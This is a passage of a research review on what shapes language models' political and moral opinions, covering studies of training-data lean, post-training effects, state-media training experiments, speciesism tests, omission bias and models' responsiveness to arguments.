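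### When two correlations are too close to separate

Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public stand-in for its training data, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents. It would be easy to conclude that the texts explain its opinions better. But both figures depend on the same 32 model answers, and the texts may also agree with Democrats, so a test for independent correlations would be wrong here. Xu and colleagues used the Williams test, which allows for the overlap. Write r₁ for the model's correlation with the texts, r₂ for its correlation with Democrats, r₃ for the correlation between texts and Democrats, and n for the number of cases. The standard formula is:

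t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[(n − 1)(1 + r₃) / D]

D = 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₃)³/4

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₃² + 2r₁r₂r₃

If r₃ were 0.3, for example, t would be about 0.3. With 32 cases, t has to reach about 2.05 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Under the same assumption, the correlation with Democrats would have had to be as low as 0.14 for the correlation with the texts to be significantly higher. So the study doesn't show whether Llama 3 70B resembles its training texts or Democratic voters more. An older model, T0, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole, but that correlation was not significantly different from its correlations with the corpora either.

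The scoring is another source of uncertainty because Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was also one of the models tested. Any slant in how it rates political text could make the corpora look more like the model than they are.

### How far the training texts lean

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political leaning of whole corpora instead of searching them for particular cases. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three families of open models whose training data barely overlap. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, and two language models labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

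About 95% of the documents in the pretraining corpora were politically neutral. Among the rest, there were 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the two post-training datasets, both from OLMo 3, the ratios were 4.47 and 6.29. The true ratios may be higher, because the labeling models identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones in a set of hand-labeled news articles.

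The researchers then compared texts and models on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state and restricting migration. A corpus's stance on an issue is

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

so 300 documents in favor and 100 against give 0.5. To find the models' stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put each statement in 72 versions and took 30 answers to each version.

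| Model | Training data compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | Main pretraining corpus | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, base | Final pretraining corpus | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3, fine-tuned | Fine-tuning data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, preference-optimized | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, finished version | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
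| Falcon 2, base | Pretraining corpus | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia, base | Pretraining corpus | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, but five of the seven rows come from one family of models. Each correlation is based on only eight data points, one per issue, so its strength is uncertain. Falcon 2's interval, for example, runs from a moderate correlation to a nearly perfect one. Correlations this high are still unlikely to be due to chance, except in the case of Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer.

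A high correlation on these issues may also arise only because the texts and the model both lean left. For example, a corpus might have stances of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 on four issues where support is the left-wing position, and −0.8, −0.8, −0.4 and −0.4 on four where support is the right-wing position. A model might have stances of 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 on the first four issues and −0.8, −0.4, −0.8 and −0.4 on the others. Within each group of four, the strengths of the corpus's and the model's stances are uncorrelated, but the overall correlation is 0.90. The real data contain some evidence that the strengths match too, since most of the corpora and most of the models had their weakest stance on law and order.

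Ceron and colleagues did not compare the models with polls. The opinions of a left-leaning population might have correlated with the models' opinions just as well as the training texts did, so only the Supreme Court study bears on whether the texts or the public match the models better.

### Do opinions appear before post-training?

Early tests suggested that models acquire their political leaning from post-training, which developers use to turn a base model into a chat model. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave eleven political orientation quizzes to 24 chat models and five base models. Most quizzes placed the chat models left of center, but not the base models.

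Rozado called the result for base models inconclusive because, on average, 42% of their responses contained no valid answer, compared with 11% for chat models. Rozado also checked a sample of the automated coding by hand and agreed with it on 93% of the chat models' responses but only 56% of the base models'.

Incoherent answers can make a model look centrist. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that the base version of OLMo answered "no" all 1,222 times, whatever the political question. On a quiz with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements, such a model would score exactly in the center without expressing a view. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found base models near the center on quizzes, but three other methods showed them leaning very mildly to the left.

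Newer evidence from Ceron and colleagues supports the view that a model's opinions originate early in training. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished model, and its stances correlated nearly as strongly with those in its training texts. Later training mostly strengthened these stances. On five of the eight issues, the stances in the fine-tuning data were also significantly stronger than those in the pretraining corpora. The old and new findings are compatible if base models have a faint lean that quizzes are too crude to detect and post-training amplifies it. OLMo 3 is the only model family in the study with public data for every training stage, so this may not hold for other models.

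### What developers add

Post-training can also give a model a stance it did not have before. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama 3 base model on two popular datasets and asked the resulting models about immigration. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutral answers barely increased and supportive ones rose by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat produces neutral models because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. If so, one developer's policy spread to other developers' models through the training data.

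Xu and colleagues looked for a similar link between OLMo's answers on the Supreme Court cases and its post-training data, and found none. But they found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one dataset and 10 in the other, so the test could easily have missed a link.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on how models respond to the balance of opinion in post-training data. They took OpinionQA questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They then trained three base models on eleven mixtures of those answers, ranging from all one group's to all the other's. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models' answers leaned further toward the dominant group than the training mixture did. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic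 answers would typically side with Democrats more than 70% of the time. Answers to other questions shifted in the same direction, but by less.

This could help explain why models so often settle on one side of questions that divide the public, since a modest majority in the training data can become near-unanimity in a model's answers. When the models reasoned before answering, the exaggeration mostly disappeared, but their answers still followed the proportions in the data. The examples in the direct-answer version gave an option without arguing for it, so the models had only the frequency of each answer to learn from. The experiment shows that models can learn a majority view from frequency alone, but it does not show what they would do if the minority's texts contained better arguments.

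Developers can undo such a lean, but not with every training method. In the same study, a second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought a Llama model back to balance from every starting point. A common form of preference optimization on an even mixture left the model close to where it had started. Post-training also affects how firmly a model holds its moral verdicts. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) found that the base model's behavior predicts little about which moral questions the finished model will give way on when a user pushes back.

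The developers' influence is hard to separate from that of the texts, because developers choose the texts. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a company's home region affects its training data, the languages its model supports and the rules for moderating answers. Some developers also influence their models more directly by using written principles in training.

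### Changing the texts

Researchers have to change a model's training texts to test whether those texts cause its opinions. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) describes an early attempt, which continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of partisan news and social media posts. The models' results on a political quiz generally moved left or right to match the leaning of the collection, but most of the shifts were small.

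The experiment in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because it includes two comparison sets. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on articles that Chinese newspapers had published from government scripts. They trained other copies of the model on either unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, or a random sample of Chinese web pages. They then asked each copy 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and compared its answers with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if training had no effect. The other two sets also raised the figure, but by less.

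Some answers reversed. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country. The copy trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still described it as autocratic.

This is good evidence that texts can change a model's political verdicts, but weaker evidence about commercial models, whose developers mix such articles into far larger corpora and then post-train extensively. But Waight and colleagues found that scripted or state-curated wording is common in a public web corpus. It appears in 3.1 million Chinese documents, about 41 times as many as come from Chinese Wikipedia, and only 12% of those documents come from known government or news sites. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media, so those phrases were probably in their training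 data.

In another test, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. This difference could also reflect the sincere opinions of people who write in Chinese. To see whether media control plays a part, the researchers looked at 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favorably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiment.

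Media control can make the majority view in training texts differ from the public's. A government can fill the web with its own position and remove criticism without changing anyone's mind. A model trained on those texts would then repeat a view that is much more common in them than among the public.

### Finding moral opinions in base models

Most of these studies concern politics. For everyday morality, there is evidence that base models already contain much information about what people approve of, even though they answer poorly when asked directly. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) extracted this information from four base models without giving the models any human judgments, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

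The method starts from a set of claims, such as "It is polite to quit a job with no notice," and randomly labels a few of them true or false. It then adds and revises labels one at a time. It keeps a change if the labels become easier for the model to predict from one another and contradict each other less. Occasionally it also accepts a change that makes the labels worse on these measures, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The final labels are the model's own most coherent set of judgments.

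On 2,024 claims from a large collection of crowd judgments, the labels were right at least 81% of the time for every model, including Llama 3.1 8B, which had done only slightly better than chance when asked directly. On everyday moral cases from the ETHICS test questions, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96%. It improved much less on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, from 49% to 60%.

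Post-training is not the only source of a model's moral judgments, and much of its effect may be to make existing ones easier to elicit. However, a "right" answer here is one that agrees with the majority, and ETHICS also excludes cases on which its annotators disagreed. An accuracy of 96% therefore shows that the model knows the consensus, not whether it could reason its way to a different view. The method may even favor conventional opinions, since the moral outlook most common in web text is probably the easiest for a model to complete consistently. Testing it on questions where the better argument supports the unpopular side would be more informative.

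### Common views or better arguments?

The best-supported explanation of models' political opinions is that they follow the majority view in the training texts. The Supreme Court study found that some models match their training texts better than they match public opinion, and the experiments show that changing the texts changes the answers. The evidence is reasonably strong for small and medium-sized open models but indirect for leading commercial models, whose developers keep the training data secret. The people who rate answers probably influence a model's opinions less than those who write the fine-tuning examples, since Bhatia and colleagues found that the usual preference data rarely changes a model's stance.

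If a model's judgments correlate with the views in its training texts, the model may be following either majority opinion or the better arguments. A good argument may persuade many writers, who then repeat it, so the corpus contains more documents for its conclusion. In that case, we couldn't tell from the correlation which of the two the model follows, just as we couldn't tell from its agreement with polls.

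Researchers could test whether a model follows majority opinion or argument quality by varying the number of documents and the quality of their arguments separately. They could train one copy of a base model on 1,000 documents that make a weak argument for one side and 100 that make a strong argument for the other, then swap the sides for a second copy. A model that follows frequency would side with the 1,000 documents both times. The scripted news experiment by Waight and colleagues comes closest to this test, because articles written from one script mostly repeat the same reasons. But neither that experiment nor any other study that compared or changed training texts rated the arguments in them.

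## Where do models already disagree with most people, and does argument explain it?

Models disagree with most people on several moral questions, including how much animals matter and whether to act or stand by. Argument could explain a few of these disagreements, but most have better explanations. A model may differ from the public because the people who wrote much of its training text do, or because its developers trained it to. If a disagreement comes from reasons that most people overlook, the model's verdicts should change when those reasons change, but not when only the wording changes.

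### Animals

The treatment of animals is a good test case because most people accept some practices despite well-known arguments against them. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that similar interests deserve equal weight, whatever the species. On this view, a pig's interest in not suffering counts as much as a dog's or a person's, and the pleasure of eating bacon is too small to outweigh it. Singer popularized the word "speciesism" for discrimination based on species.

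*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in three ways. The first test used SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 short first-person statements that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and three people checked. In one statement the speaker loves a new pigskin jacket, and in another the speaker enjoys shooting pheasants. Just over half (536) concern meat. The researchers asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and, separately, whether it was morally wrong.

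On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. Llama 3.3 70B condemned the most (53%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the fewest (19%). The 86% figure is of limited use because every statement in the set is speciesist by design, so a model that applied the label to everything would score 100%. No people took this test, but most would probably condemn fewer than a third of the statements, which cover topics such as goose liver and leather boots. If so, the models are more critical than most people.

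The second test, the Speciesism Scale, does have human answers to compare with. Respondents rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with six claims such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to", and a higher score means a more speciesist attitude. A sample of 1,122 Americans averaged 3.64. All seven models scored lower, from 1.84 for DeepSeek-R1 to 3.30 for Llama 4 Maverick. Their average was 2.44, about one standard deviation below the human mean. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one American in six scores that low.

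The same models favored humans more strongly than people did when lives were at stake. In one set of dilemmas, two boats are sinking and the respondent can save only one. In some, a single human is on one boat and 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs are on the other. Each choice gets a weight that grows with the number of passengers:

weight = log₂(2x)

Here x is the larger of the two numbers. The weights for 1, 2, 10 and 100 are 1, 2, 4.32 and 7.64. They add up to 14.97, which is the score for always saving humans. A score of 0 means no preference.

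| Respondents | Humans over dogs | Humans over pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 5 to 9 | 0.24 | 4.58 |
| Adults | 9.89 | 12.30 |
| Seven models | 13.41 to 14.97 | 14.31 to 14.97 |

Another set of dilemmas involved a dying human, a dying chimpanzee and one dose of medicine. When both had the same cognitive capacities, all seven models answered that saving either was equally right, while people clearly favored the human. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacities, five of the models preferred to save the chimpanzee, but people still preferred the human.

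In the third test, four models continued phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, they approved or did not object 59.4% of the time on average. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused or objected 95% of the time. They also used euphemisms (53.8% against 22.2%) and rationalized the violence (19.4% against 0.6%) more often for farmed animals. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception and objected to 71.1% of the phrases about farmed animals.

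### Would Singer's argument produce this pattern?

Some of these answers fit the argument. If species makes no moral difference in itself, a human and a chimpanzee with the same capacities have similar claims to the medicine, and the models answered that way. The boat dilemmas are harder to interpret. Singer's principle doesn't imply that a dog's life is as valuable as a person's, and Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that longer lives or duties to dependents could justify saving the human. But these reasons would have to outweigh the lives of a hundred dogs, so the models' near-perfect scores look more like the result of a rule that humans come first.

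The models' verdicts on everyday practices fit the argument from suffering poorly. Models condemned 49% of the statements about fur, 38% about hunting, 30% about leather and 28% about meat. The argument gives no reason to be most lenient about meat, for which people slaughter more than 70 billion farmed animals a year. The order matches Western custom, which restricts fur and treats meat as normal.

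The models' treatment of pigs and dogs is also inconsistent. When asked to choose between one dog and one pig on the sinking boats, models mostly answered that they couldn't decide, while people favored the dog. Yet models readily continued phrases about slaughtering pigs and refused to continue similar phrases about dogs. Part of this difference may come from safety rules, because killing a dog is a crime in many places, while a phrase about eating chicken could be the start of a recipe.

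The models were generally more sympathetic to animals when a question stated the moral issue openly, and closer to conventional views when a speaker described ordinary life. Differences in who writes each kind of text in the training data could explain both results. People who write about legal rights for chimpanzees tend to care about animal ethics, while people who write about boots and dinners mostly see nothing wrong with them. A model that repeated the usual view in each kind of text would score low on the Speciesism Scale and still accept the pigskin jacket. Nobody has tested this explanation. The training data probably also contained the scale, so a low score may partly reflect knowledge of which answers count as prejudiced.

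Better reasoning doesn't seem to bring models closer to Singer's conclusion. Three successive Claude Sonnet models condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the SpeciesismBench statements, and each new Gemini version condemned fewer than the last. DeepSeek's reasoning model condemned more than its ordinary one (40% against 33%), but OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini condemned fewer than GPT-4o (23% against 36%).

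The developers' role in this is unclear. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) found some evidence that training centered on human interests leads models to spread harmful attitudes toward animals, but it calls for more research on how that training affects decisions about animals' interests.

All the models in *Speciesism in AI* date from 2025 or earlier. Researchers have since built other tests, including MANTA, which hides an animal welfare issue in an ordinary request and then pushes back three times. MANTA can show whether a model raises the issue unprompted, which the Speciesism Scale can't. But *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) notes that these tests score only written answers, so they don't show whether a model would act on its stated concern.

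### Are models more permissive than the world?

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that models rated moral issues as more acceptable than people did. The researchers used 19 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in 55 countries, on subjects such as divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes. On a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), people averaged −0.58 and five models averaged between 0.10 and 0.47. On eight topics from a Pew survey of 39 countries, people averaged −0.24 and the models averaged between 0.16 and 0.25. The researchers conclude that the models hold a rather liberal view typical of rich Western societies.

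This evidence is weak. The models were small, old ones such as GPT-2, and they did not state moral judgments. Each score measures how much more probability a model assigned to a sentence such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" than to the same sentence with "never", averaged with other word pairs such as "right" and "wrong". A positive score could mean only that the approving words are more common in text. The 19 topics also include theft, terrorism and wife-beating, which Western liberals reject, so an average of 0.47 is a strange result for a model with liberal views.

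The survey averages may also be too low, because the researchers replaced missing answers with 0 on a scale that started at 1 ("never justifiable").

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, put the same 19 questions to much stronger models, ten from American companies and ten from Chinese ones. They also used a 36-item questionnaire about values such as loyalty, equality and purity. They adjusted each respondent's ratings to average zero, so the results can show which acts a model rates as more justifiable than others, but not whether models are more permissive overall. On both surveys, all the models resembled Americans more than Chinese people.

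On the World Values Survey questions, the nationality of the people compared with the models affected similarity about ten times as much as the extra match between Chinese models and Chinese people (0.30 against 0.03). Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese national, only slightly reduced its lean toward American views. China's government requires the country's models to embed socialist values, so developers' intentions do not easily explain this result. The large amount of American writing in the training texts is a likelier cause. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on answers from American models.

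A model that disagrees with the Chinese public in this way may only be agreeing with the American public, and no argument is needed to explain that. But models do not match Americans exactly either. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared many models with a nationally representative human sample and found that models and people rely on different moral concerns, such as care or loyalty. The differences grew as models became more capable. That counts against the idea that better models copy the public more accurately, but it doesn't show whether authors, developers or arguments cause the differences.

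### A preference for doing nothing

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models differ from people in a way that moral argument explains poorly. The study gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to 285 Americans and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the dilemmas, the models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models favored inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

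Some philosophers defend a related principle, that doing harm is worse than allowing it. This could justify inaction when acting means killing or lying, but it gives no reason to prefer inaction when acting breaks no rule.

In conflicts over the common good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. Models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. Averaged over both versions, the models would look far more generous than people (about 75% against 50%), but the entire difference comes from cases where the generous choice is to change nothing. An argument for helping others is no stronger when helping is the default.

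The wording of the question also affected the models' answers more than people's. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" versions of a question. The models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points, and the models tended to answer "no".

Developers' training is the best explanation for these two biases. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the base model didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Base models can look unbiased because they answer incoherently, but that is less likely for Centaur, which was trained to predict people's choices. This evidence comes from a single model family.

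### Do newer models still do it?

The preference for inaction persists in some newer models but not in all. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested 13 models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering, and a friend could put it down. The first version asks whether the driver will have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. A driver who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer yes and then no. Answering no to both leads to opposite outcomes for the deer, and the study counts that as omission bias. Six of the models show the range of results:

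| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 54.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | −2.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | −2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16.4 |

The difference is more informative than the first column, because a model that guessed would answer yes to both about as often as no to both. By this measure, GPT-4o has no clear preference for inaction, although it was one of the four models Cheung and colleagues studied. Gemini 2.0 Flash leans toward action.

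Lee and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their results can't show whether newer models favor inaction more than people do. They also chose dilemmas on which a model imitating five ethical theories had reached opposing verdicts. This raised the average rate of omission bias in the eight main models to 30%, compared with 17% on randomly selected dilemmas. In this test, "no" always means inaction, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's result could come from the preference for the word "no" that Huang found in the same model.

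Huang's experiments included models from 2026, and each of the 23 model configurations was biased toward at least one form of answer. Sonnet 5, unlike Sonnet 4.5, leaned toward "yes". On yes-or-no questions, the Gemini models favored whichever option came first, while Claude models with a sizable order bias favored the last. A moral argument can't explain a preference for the first option on a list. Such effects also cast doubt on older comparisons with people. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers could change when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

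Reasoning before answering weakened the preference for inaction in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The rate of "no" to both versions of a dilemma fell from 30.0% to 14.0% when the eight main models reasoned step by step, and to 20.7% when they first stated a general moral principle. If the preference had come from an argument, we would expect reasoning to preserve it. However, some answers only moved to the opposite error, with "yes" to both rising from 6.2% to 14.3% under step-by-step reasoning. When models gave a tentative answer first and then argued against it, omission bias rose to 40.4%.

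### Changing the reasons in a dilemma

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) provide better evidence that models respond to reasons. They started with dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages, and changed one morally relevant detail at a time. One version spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, another added vivid suffering, and another replaced strangers with the decision-maker's own family. They measured how much each change raised the probability of breaking the rule.

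Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. For most models, the stated consequences had the largest effect. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, family ties had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and consequences (8.3). Consequences therefore ranked higher for most models than for people, but the models did not clearly respond to them more strongly than people did.

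An argument that gives everyone's interests equal weight would produce this ranking, since the hostages have the same interests whoever their relatives are, but so would training a model to be impartial. The human sample is small, and some models did not fit the pattern, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which responded less to consequences than to the other changes. Turning on the models' extended reasoning made little difference, so the responses did not depend on working through an argument at length.

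### Do models agree with philosophers?

If arguments explained why models disagree with the public, we might expect models to side with people who study moral arguments professionally. No good study has tested whether they do. The closest is *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025), which had a language model impersonate each of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and answer 30 questions about whether science describes reality as it is. The imitations' views were close to the real ones on average, but more consistent with one another. Because the questions were not about ethics and the instructions told the model about each person's background and beliefs, the study shows how well a model can imitate experts, but not whether its own moral judgments agree with those of experts.

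Dolan mentions a study in which people rated models' moral advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. But those ratings show which advice the raters preferred, and a model could get high ratings by telling people what they already believed.

A better study would ask models for their own verdicts on moral questions where most philosophers disagree with most of the public. The PhilPapers survey has already polled professional philosophers on topics such as whether eating animals is permissible. Even if models sided with the philosophers, they might only be repeating a majority view from academic writing.

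## Can an opposing argument change a model's moral verdict?

Opposing arguments often change models' verdicts on contested questions, but how often depends on the model and on how researchers present the argument. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas. In the debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict on six dilemmas and Gemini revised its first verdict on 412. A change of verdict doesn't show whether the model responded to the reasons or would move toward any text that takes a side.

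### A test with 107 contested issues

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how arguments affect nine models' answers. They took 107 American debates from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that sets out the case for each side. The debates cover moral issues, such as assisted dying and the death penalty, as well as non-moral ones, such as whether golf is a sport. The site has 1,015 arguments on these issues, all written by people and backed by citations.

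Models tend to agree with whatever a question implies, so the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite each question in neutral terms. "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" became a choice between two positions, A and B. Each question had six wordings, made up of three versions and the same three with the positions reversed. A model answered each wording 15 times, giving 90 answers for each set of arguments.

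Each model first answered without reading any arguments, to establish its starting stance. It then answered after reading arguments for only one side, after reading three for one side and one for the other, and after reading equal numbers for both. Five models judged all 107 issues. To save money, the researchers gave the GPT and Grok models only ten issues on which those five strongly disagreed.

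In 222 of the 575 combinations of a model and an issue (38.6%), at least 95% of the model's initial answers took the same side. On 21 issues, all five models were this one-sided and took the same side as one another. For example, they all supported medical aid in dying and school vaccine mandates, and opposed book bans.

The less one-sided stances may partly reflect the wording. On six of the twelve most disputed issues, Llama 3.1 8B took the "pro" side in exactly 83.3% of its answers, or five sixths. A model would get this figure if it always took the "pro" side on five of the six wordings and the opposite side on the sixth.

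### What the open-mindedness score measures

Triedman and Shmatikov combine the results for each issue into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × sum of (weight × change in share × flip) / 9

The change in share is how far the proportion of "pro" answers moved from the starting stance. Flip is 1 if the most common answer changed and 0 if it didn't. The weight is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one split, and 3 for a balanced set. In the researchers' example, a model starts at 67% "pro" and falls to 14% when given mostly "con" arguments. This adds 2 × 0.53 × 1 = 1.06 to the sum, or about 12 points to the score for that issue. A model's overall score is its average over all issues.

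| Model | All 107 issues | Ten disputed issues |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | not tested | 10.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | 9.40 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.14 | 7.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.25 | 7.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.38 | 7.06 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.19 | 6.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.40 | 6.31 |
| Grok 3 mini | not tested | 5.67 |

No sensible model could score near 100, so these scores are not as low as they look. To score 100, a model that started entirely "pro" would have to turn entirely "con" every time, even after reading only "pro" arguments. A model that always sided with the larger number of arguments, and kept its starting view when the numbers were equal, would flip only when most or all of the arguments opposed it. It would score 100 × (1 + 2)/9 = 33. Against that benchmark, an overall score of 7 would mean complete flips on about a fifth of the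 issues, or smaller shifts on more of them.

The score also ignores shifts that don't flip a model's answer, such as a fall from 100% to 55% "pro". Triedman and Shmatikov describe models as open-minded on most issues, but their definition requires only that two different sets of arguments can lead a model to different answers.

### What moved and what didn't

On average, every model moved toward the side with more arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it. Opposition dropped to 59.4% when the model read three arguments against removal and one in favor.

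A single opposing argument sometimes had a very large effect. Llama 3.1 405B judged the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, negatively in 100% of its answers when it had read only arguments against the law, but in only 6.7% when one argument in favor was added. A model that weighed four arguments equally would be unlikely to change its answers that much. If Llama already favored the law, the added argument may have been enough to restore its original view. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

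Each of the five models given the full test had issues on which even one-sided arguments didn't change its stance. Four of them also had issues on which arguments shifted the stance in the opposite direction, usually by a few points, though one-sided arguments against banning TikTok raised Llama 3.1 8B's support for a ban by 12.2 points.

Claude Opus 4 had 26 of these wrong-way shifts, more than any other model, but most of them probably come from refusals. With no arguments in the prompt, it declined to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time and on reparations for slavery 74.4% of the time. When the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones, it stopped refusing. When a model stops refusing, its "pro" and "con" shares can both rise, so an argument against a position can appear to increase support for it. This may also have raised Opus 4's open-mindedness score, since going from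 a refusal to an answer changes its most common response.

### Arguments about the wrong topic

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) used much shorter arguments, each one plain sentence. It covered 30 divisive questions about history, politics and religion, with three to seven arguments for the same side of each question. Five open models answered every question 50 times with the arguments and, as a control, 50 times without them. The most common response counted as the model's answer.

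When asked whether they agreed or disagreed with the chosen side, no model agreed on more than one of the 30 questions without arguments. When the arguments came first in a single paragraph, models agreed on between 3 (Gemma 3 4B) and 17 (Mistral 7B) of the questions. But when asked to confirm the viewpoint with a yes or no, they avoided taking a side with or without the arguments. Across the whole study, most answers that began as neutral or opposed stayed that way.

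As a control, Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones from other questions. Llama 3.3 70B agreed on one question without arguments and on 14 with the matching arguments. With arguments from another question of the same type, it again agreed on one, so the effect requires relevant text.

Cisneros-Velarde also takes this as evidence against sycophancy, but that doesn't follow. An argument about the wrong topic gives the model neither a reason to change its answer nor a hint about which answer the user wants. A better control would state the user's position on the right topic without giving a reason.

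### Ten rounds of discussion

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested what happens when a model can reply to an opposing argument. They generated moral dilemmas from 39 principles in *Justice*, by the political philosopher Michael Sandel. In one, street artists have a permit to gather in a public square but not to use loudspeakers or projectors, and the city must decide whether to let them perform. The researchers also used requests from a safety dataset that one model would answer and another would refuse.

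In one experiment, pairs of models from different companies took opposite sides and argued for up to ten rounds. Before and after each debate, both models chose which of two opposing statements they agreed with more. Each pair had 180 conversations, covering 30 dilemmas and 30 safety requests three times each. After debate, GPT-5 switched sides in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9% and GPT-OSS-120B in 24.4%.

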